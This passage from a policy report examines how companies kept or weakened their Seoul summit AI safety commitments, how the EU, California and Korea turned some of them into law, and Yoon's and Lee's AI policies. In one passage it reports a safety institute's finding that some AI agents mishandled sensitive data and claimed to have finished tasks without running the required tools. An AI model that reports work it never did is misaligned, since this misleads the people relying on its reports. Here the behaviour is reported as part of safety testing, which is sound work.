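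The findings on thresholds are more damaging, because the Seoul text included a specific commitment on them. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Companies often defined thresholds with words like "severe" or "acceptable" and no measurable condition, which makes it hard for an outsider to tell when a model has crossed one. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as pausing development, and often did not make clear who had the final say.

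The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, checked the first 16 signatories against their Seoul promises when the deadline arrived. It found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part, and gave six of them an F. The highest grade was Anthropic's B-. Meta and xAI were among the ten, although both had published something by then. The group also considered the thresholds vague across the industry. Its director, Tyler Johnston, still called the Seoul commitments "an extraordinary step forward".

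### Naver and Samsung

Naver, Korea's largest search company, published its *AI Safety Framework* less than four weeks after the summit. The framework covered two kinds of risk, loss of control and misuse. For loss of control, Naver aimed to evaluate its systems every three months, and sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. For misuse, it sorted systems by purpose and by the safety measures they needed. Under the framework, only qualified users would have access to a system for developing biochemical materials, for example, and Naver would withhold any system that needed extensive safety measures until it had "adequately reduced" the risks.

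METR counted that last rule as a condition for halting deployment, but found no capability thresholds in the framework and no conditions for halting development. The sixfold increase determined when Naver would test again, but the framework did not specify which test result would be intolerable. Naver has a partial defence, because the Seoul text allows companies to base thresholds on things other than capabilities, including the setting in which they deploy a model. But Naver would still need a threshold that somebody could check, and "adequately reduced" is not specific enough.

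In July 2026, Naver replaced this version with *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026). Edaily reported that Naver had widened its focus from individual models to services that may use several models, and had replaced its single performance standard with an assessment of context, use and impact. Zhu traced 17 commitments from the old version and judged that Naver had weakened or removed 11 and strengthened four. Naver replaced the quarterly target and the sixfold trigger with an impact assessment before a service launches and evaluations afterwards. In September, Naver described a system with 110 types of risk and 10,000 checks, according to Edaily's *네이버, AI 안전도 서비스별로 관리한다…110개 위험 쪼개고 1만건 검증* (2026).

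This makes sense for Naver's business, since the same model can cause different problems in search, shopping and weather forecasts, but it fits the Seoul commitments less well. Whether an AI system could escape human control or help people make weapons depends heavily on the underlying model, and a company that organises its checks around services may notice such abilities late.

Samsung, the other Korean signatory, has published a safety framework for on-device AI (models that run on a phone or other product). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* mentions it but does not count it as one of the twelve. By that count, the two signatories from South Korea, which co-hosted the summit, produced one framework, and it had no capability thresholds when METR examined it.

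### Disputes and revisions

Outsiders rarely see enough of a company's testing to know whether it follows its framework, so disputes have tended to be about what companies publish and when. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments because it had not published details of its safety tests when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March. Google replied that it was honouring the commitments and that outside testers had examined the model. The dispute is hard to settle because companies promised "public transparency" about how they carry out the commitments but did not promise to publish test results on the day of a release.

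A company can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it, and Anthropic is the clearest case. In its first framework, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay new models whenever its safety procedures could not keep up. The October 2024 version replaced this with a weaker general promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and Zhu found no mention of the change in Anthropic's list of revisions. A specific promise to pause training remained until February 2026. Under it, Anthropic would stop training a model that matched one requiring stronger security until that security was in place.

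Version 3.0 dropped this promise. Anthropic now says that if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. The company explained that it wanted commitments that were "difficult but still achievable in the current environment", and that the whole industry would have to deal with the larger risks together.

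Anthropic's reasoning has some merit, because a pause by one developer does little to reduce the danger if its rivals continue. But the companies in Seoul promised to stop if they could not keep a model's risks below their thresholds, and they made no exception for close competition. Anthropic can cite the clause that lets companies change their approach and explain why, but that clause covers how a company meets the commitments and is hard to read as permission to drop one.

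Other leading companies also allowed themselves to take competitors into account. In April 2025, OpenAI said it may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protections. Under Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, the company may consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it. The day before the summit, Yoon and Sunak had warned of a race to the bottom. Clauses like these give one company a reason to lower its standards when another does. Stelling's team also raised the concern that companies could collectively weaken their standards.

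Some weaker promises are still compatible with the Seoul text. In April 2026, Meta changed its rule for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and recorded the change in its own list. The Seoul commitments allow deployment once mitigations have brought the risk below the threshold, so Meta's earlier rule was stricter than they required. xAI's revisions are harder to defend. It replaced a numerical limit on how often its model could give dishonest answers in a test with a general criterion for acceptable risk. Zhu found no public explanation of this or any of xAI's other revisions, although the Seoul signatories had promised to explain changes.

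Zhu traced revisions at seven companies and found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. The share falls to a little under half when 173 new commitments are included. The companies' published explanations failed to clearly identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. Language models did much of the classification and only Zhu checked it by hand, so the exact percentages are less certain than the direction.

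### From promises to law

Supporters of voluntary promises can point out that the European Union and California now require what companies first did by choice. A new kind of rule is easier to write when several companies have already tried it, and harder for the rest to dismiss as impractical. The Seoul summit helped raise the number of companies with safety frameworks from three to twelve in nine months.

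In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework with measurable levels of risk, at least one of which the model has not yet reached. They must review the framework at least once a year and send the office any update within five business days, explaining how and why it changed. The code does not require the kind of publication promised in Seoul, so a company could satisfy the AI Office without making its framework public.

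California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They face penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework, though Stelling's team noted that it was legally unclear what would count as a violation. These penalties are the biggest difference from Seoul, where a company that ignored its framework risked only its reputation.

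Both sets of rules still let companies decide much of what they commit to. A Californian developer chooses its own thresholds and can loosen them later if it publishes a reason. Strict enforcement might encourage vaguer promises, since it is hard to violate a commitment that says only that a company "may consider" something. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. That would show when a company weakens its commitments, but regulators would need further powers to prevent it.

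### The pledges of 2026

Governments and companies have continued to make voluntary agreements alongside these laws. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball described a four-point plan built around internal controls and independent audits. Mascellino (2026) added in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it covers oversight by company boards. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the agreement as a step towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

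Independent audits could fill the largest gap in the Seoul commitments, the lack of evidence about what companies do. Stelling's team found that seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero even on internal audit. But an auditor who checks a company against its own framework will pass a company that has weakened the framework first. All six signatories of the White House pledge had also signed in Seoul and published frameworks, so the pledge puts no new pressure on the eight Seoul signatories that had not published one.

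The Dumfries House Principles, announced in December 2026, are more general than the promises companies made in Seoul. LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the ten principles set out a "human-centred approach" to developing and using AI. The Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit that organises conferences, drafted them after King Charles III invited those involved to a meeting in Scotland two months earlier. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI all signed them, and all five had already made promises in Seoul.

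## Yoon's AI policy at home and what outlasted his removal

At the summit, Yoon said that Korea would pursue safety, innovation and inclusion together. At home he had ministries and a budget to pursue these goals, but his opponents held a majority in the National Assembly for his whole term. His government founded a safety institute and backed a general AI law, but neither was in place until his presidency was collapsing. It put large sums into AI after cutting the national research budget. Its main attempt to spread the benefits of AI was to introduce AI textbooks in schools, which had official status for a single school term.

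### A small safety institute

The science minister, Lee Jong-ho, announced the AI safety institute in May 2024, saying that Koreans' anxiety about AI's risks could not be ignored, according to Daum's *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024). The institute would be part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state-funded laboratory. The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024) described the opening on 27 November as a follow-up to the summit, and the Korea AI Safety Institute's *AISI Career* page links its mission to the Seoul Declaration. Yoon declared martial law six days after the opening, so the institute has done almost all its work without him.

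The government planned a modest AI Safety Research Institute. The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November* reported that ten ETRI employees and some seconded staff would run it at first, with about 20 more people joining after 2025. The institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, promised "a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*.

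By September 2026, only six people at the institute were testing models, according to documents obtained by Lee Jeong-heon, a lawmaker from the formerly opposition, now ruling party, and published in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* (김, 2026). They had five servers for running AI models, two of them rented. The institute's 2026 budget was 8.9 billion won (about $6 million), while Britain's equivalent had about 14 times as much and more than 100 technical staff. Lee's office doubted that Korea could properly examine the largest models with this equipment. Lee wants to amend the AI Basic Act to give the institute its own budget and control over hiring.

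The quality of the tests is hard to judge because the institute published so little about them. *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (이, 2026) reported that the institute tested 42 Korean and foreign models between January 2025 and April 2026 but released little more than the models' names and the subjects of the tests. Its first detailed report, published in June 2026, covered joint tests with Singapore of whether AI agents leak sensitive data. Some agents did their tasks well but still mishandled the data, and some claimed to have finished a job without running the tools it required. The report did not name the models. Kim said the institute would now publish as much as it could unless the company objected, which gives companies a way to keep the worst results private.

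The institute also has no right to test a model before its release and no power to stop the release. Kim told 김 (2026), in *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*, that companies do not give evaluators access just because they want it. He thought Korea would need both diplomacy and new rules to get access.

### The AI Basic Act

Korea's general AI law took two attempts. In February 2023 a parliamentary subcommittee approved a bill based on the principle of allowing new AI first and regulating it later. Civic groups and the National Human Rights Commission opposed that principle, and the bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024. The next Assembly merged 19 bills into one. Its science committee passed the merged bill a week before Yoon declared martial law, and the full Assembly adopted it on 26 December 2024 by 260 votes to 1, twelve days after impeaching him. Yoon's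 science ministry had pressed for the law, but lawmakers from both main parties got it passed during the constitutional crisis.

The act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users in advance when a product relies on generative AI, and must label what it produces, with clearer notice for deepfakes. Operators of "high-impact" AI, such as systems used in health care, hiring or loan decisions, must manage risks, keep a human in charge and be able to explain results as far as technically possible. Developers of very large models must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. The government set the threshold for these models at 10^26 computing operations in training. This threshold is easy to check, but a developer with efficient methods could build a dangerous model using less computation.

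The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, which is negligible for a large AI company. The law fines only three failures: not telling users about the AI, not appointing a local representative when a foreign company needs one, and disobeying a correction order. A developer that skips its risk assessment is therefore fined only if the ministry orders it to comply and it refuses. The ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year, so the first fine could not come before January 2027.

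Civic groups complained that the act bans no uses of AI and offers little to people harmed by AI systems, while many startups said they did not know which duties applied to them. Lawmakers have proposed both tightening and loosening the act. In *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, 안 (2026) counted nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August. One would let the government designate and manage models that threaten national security or public safety, which its sponsors said the act did not adequately cover. Another would drop the labelling duty when AI only helps with simple edits, such as colour correction.

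### The deepfake crisis

Abroad, Yoon had mostly treated deepfakes as a source of fake news. In August 2024, Korean journalists and students exposed Telegram chat rooms, many organised by school or university, whose members were turning social media photographs of girls and women they knew into sexual deepfakes. Police recorded 1,202 cases of deepfake sexual crime in 2024, up from 180 the year before. They caught 682 suspects, 548 of them teenagers. Publicity and a police crackdown probably prompted many more victims to come forward, so the abuse may have grown less than the number of recorded cases.

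On 27 August Yoon told his cabinet to root out digital sex crimes. The National Assembly passed a new law on sexual deepfakes on 26 September, and it took effect in October. Until then, prosecutors had to show that someone who made a sexual deepfake of an adult intended to distribute it, and keeping or watching one was not a crime. The new law removed the need to prove intent and raised the maximum sentence for making or distributing such images from five years to seven. People who knowingly possess, buy, store or watch them now face up to three years in prison.

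The state responded quickly once the scandal broke, but critics objected to its record over the previous two years. Soon after Yoon took office, the justice ministry reassigned Seo Ji-hyun, the prosecutor who led its task force on digital sex crimes, and most of the task force's outside experts resigned in protest. Yoon had also campaigned to abolish the gender equality ministry, which supports victims, and it had been without a minister since February 2024. The gap in the law predated his government, and the Assembly was as responsible as he was for closing it. But when lawmakers banned deepfakes from election campaigns for the 90 days before a vote, in December 2023, they could also have acted on sexual deepfakes, and the government could have asked them to do so.

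### The top-three aim and the research cut

Yoon's government wanted Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers, a goal officials shortened to "AI G3". In April 2024 he announced that the country would invest 9.4 trillion won (about $7 billion) in AI and AI chips by 2027 and create a 1.4 trillion won fund for chip companies. Korea dominates the memory chip market but has a small share of the market for AI processors, and the plan was meant to narrow that gap.

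On 26 September, the day the Assembly passed the deepfake law, Yoon launched the National AI Committee and chaired it himself. Its plans included a national computing centre costing up to 2 trillion won. They also included 65 trillion won of private investment in AI by 2027, which companies were expected to make but the government could not guarantee. The computing centre's first two tenders, in May and June 2025, drew no bids, partly because the state insisted on a 51% stake.

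Researchers had reason to be sceptical of these ambitions. In June 2023, Yoon had ordered a from-scratch review of government research spending and blamed "cartels" for dividing the money among themselves. The government then cut the research budget from 31.1 trillion won in 2023 to 26.5 trillion in 2024, the first cut in more than 30 years. That 4.6 trillion won cut was about half of what Yoon later promised for AI and AI chips over several years.

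Officials answered that they had moved some spending to other parts of the budget and protected strategic technologies, including AI. Scientists replied that the government had not named any cartel, that the cuts hit projects already under way, and that students and young researchers would lose their pay first. The last point matters for AI because the field depends on people with doctorates, and research grants often pay for their training. In February 2024, security guards carried Shin Min-ki out of his graduation ceremony at KAIST, a leading science university, after he shouted at Yoon to restore the money. The government raised the budget to 29.6 trillion won for 2025, still below the 2023 level.

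### Textbooks and inclusion

Yoon's education minister, Lee Ju-ho, presented AI textbooks as a way to make schooling fairer. The software would work out each pupil's level from their answers and set suitable exercises. Teachers would see who was struggling, and children whose families could not afford private tutors would get individual help. Schools were to start using the textbooks in March 2025 for mathematics, English and computing.

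More than 56,000 people signed a petition in 2024 asking the government to postpone the AI digital textbooks. Parents worried about screen time and reading ability, and wanted evidence that the software improved learning. Teachers' unions said their members had too little time to examine the products and learn how to use them, since the ministry approved the final versions only months before classes began. Regional education offices worried about the subscription fees, which they would have to pay every year.

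On 26 December 2024, in the same sitting that passed the AI Basic Act, the Assembly voted to strip the textbooks of their official status and make them supplementary "educational materials". Schools have to use official textbooks, but each school can choose whether to use supplementary materials. Choi Sang-mok, the finance minister and by then acting president, vetoed the bill in January but let schools decide during the first year. About a third adopted the textbooks, including nearly all schools in Daegu but fewer than one in ten in Sejong, so a policy meant to equalise opportunity left access dependent on where a child lived. In August 2025, the Assembly passed the change again, under a president who supported it, and the number of schools using the textbooks roughly halved that autumn.

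The Digital Inclusion Act was less prominent but lasted longer. The ministry had promised the law when it launched the Digital Bill of Rights. It passed in the same December sitting and took effect in January 2026. The Act requires the government to plan for digital access and education, and provides a legal basis for duties such as making self-service kiosks usable by disabled and older people.

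### Martial law, removal and the trials

Yoon declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent troops and police to the National Assembly. Lawmakers broke through the blockade and voted the decree down within hours, as ABC News' *South Korean prosecutor seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon* (2026) reported. They impeached him on 14 December, which suspended his powers, and the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025. His lawyers say he wanted to warn the public that the opposition was paralysing the government. The court that tried him for insurrection found that he had meant to seize the legislature, arrest opponents and rule without checks.

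That court sentenced Yoon to life in prison in February 2026. He has appealed, and prosecutors are seeking the death penalty, although South Korea has not executed anyone since 1997. The Seoul High Court will rule on 26 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026). In July 2026 the Supreme Court issued a final ruling upholding his separate seven-year sentence for bypassing cabinet members, falsifying the martial law proclamation and using his security service to resist arrest, according to ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026).

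On 4 December 2026, an appeals court reduced a third sentence against Yoon from 30 years to 23. It found that he had approved drone flights into North Korea to provoke a response and create conditions for martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). In November, a court upheld a suspended 18-month sentence for false statements in his 2022 election campaign. His lawyers would appeal to the Supreme Court, according to Jung's *Yoon loses appeal in election law case* (2026). Yoon won one appeal case, in September, when he was acquitted of perjury for the second time, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon acquitted of perjury in appellate trial* (2026).

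ABC News noted that the crisis also paralysed South Korea's high-level diplomacy. The Paris AI summit took place eight weeks after the impeachment, while Yoon was suspended, and Choi stayed in Korea. Korea endorsed the Paris statement, and its safety institute kept working with its foreign counterparts, so officials stayed in contact. The country was in no position to press other leaders for the severe-risk thresholds discussed in Seoul, though a Korean president in Paris would probably not have secured them either.

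### What Lee kept and changed

Lee Jae Myung, Yoon's liberal rival, won an early election in June 2025. He resumed top-level AI diplomacy, chairing a UN Security Council debate on AI in September and hosting an Asia-Pacific summit in the autumn that adopted a joint AI initiative. His domestic AI policy resembles Yoon's more than their rivalry would suggest.

| Policy | Under Yoon or the acting presidents | Under Lee |
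|---|---|---|
| National aim | Top three in AI | The same |
| Safety institute | Opened November 2024 | Same institute and director |
| AI Basic Act | Passed December 2024 | In force January 2026, with a grace period |
| Presidential committee | National AI Committee | Replaced by the National AI Strategy Committee, September 2025 |
| Government research budget | 26.5 trillion won in 2024, 29.6 trillion in 2025 | 35.3 trillion proposed for 2026 |
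| AI textbooks | Official textbooks, optional in the first year | Supplementary materials from August 2025 |

Kim Myung-joo, the institute's director, signed an agreement with OpenAI on 17 June 2026. His term runs until November 2027, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Professor Kim Myung-joo of Seoul Women's University Appointed as the First Director*. IANS's *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026) reported that only the United States, Britain and Japan had made similar agreements with the company before. The two sides will exchange technical information and develop safety tests that reflect the Korean language and Korean society. Such tests are useful because, as Kim has pointed out, the same model can get different safety results in Korean and in English. But five months later, Kim still described access to unreleased models as an unsolved problem.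 The science ministry also signed agreements with Google DeepMind and Anthropic that spring and summer, so Lee has given Yoon's institute more partners than it had when it opened.

Lee's message to the world has been more commercial than Yoon's. On 24 July 2026 he presented a "San Francisco AI Declaration" to about 150 executives, investors and researchers, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia (AsiaOne, *South Korea President Lee hosts US tech summit*, 2026). Yoon had asked foreign audiences for common rules and a body to write them, while Lee offered chips, factories and a place to try out AI in industry and cities. Yi (2026), in *$950 bil. chip partnerships reinforce Korea's place in global AI supply chain*, also quoted Lee promising to share the benefits with the whole world and narrow the gap with developing countries, which is close to Yoon's language on inclusion. The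 company deals announced alongside the speech were mostly for chips, and owe more to worldwide demand for memory than to either president.

The largest change is in how much the state spends and on what. In June 2025, Lee's government began a project to build Korean models with at least 95% of the performance of the world's best. By September 2026, it was reconsidering whether to hold the final round of the contest between the teams building them (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). Days later, it announced a bigger frontier AI project, in which the state will invest 4.7 trillion won from 2027, mostly in 10,000 Nvidia processors, and participating companies must match the investment (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*).

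Safety spending has not kept pace with other AI spending. The science ministry's plan for 2027 has 6.149 trillion won for AI performance and infrastructure and 27.4 billion for safety and trust, a ratio of 224 to 1, according to figures from a lawmaker in Lee's own party, reported in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026). The ratio was 36 to 1 in 2024, under Yoon. The comparison makes Lee look worse than he is, because safety spending would still rise by 36% in 2027. But spending on performance and infrastructure would rise by 116%, and a single purchase of servers would cost 140 times the whole safety budget.
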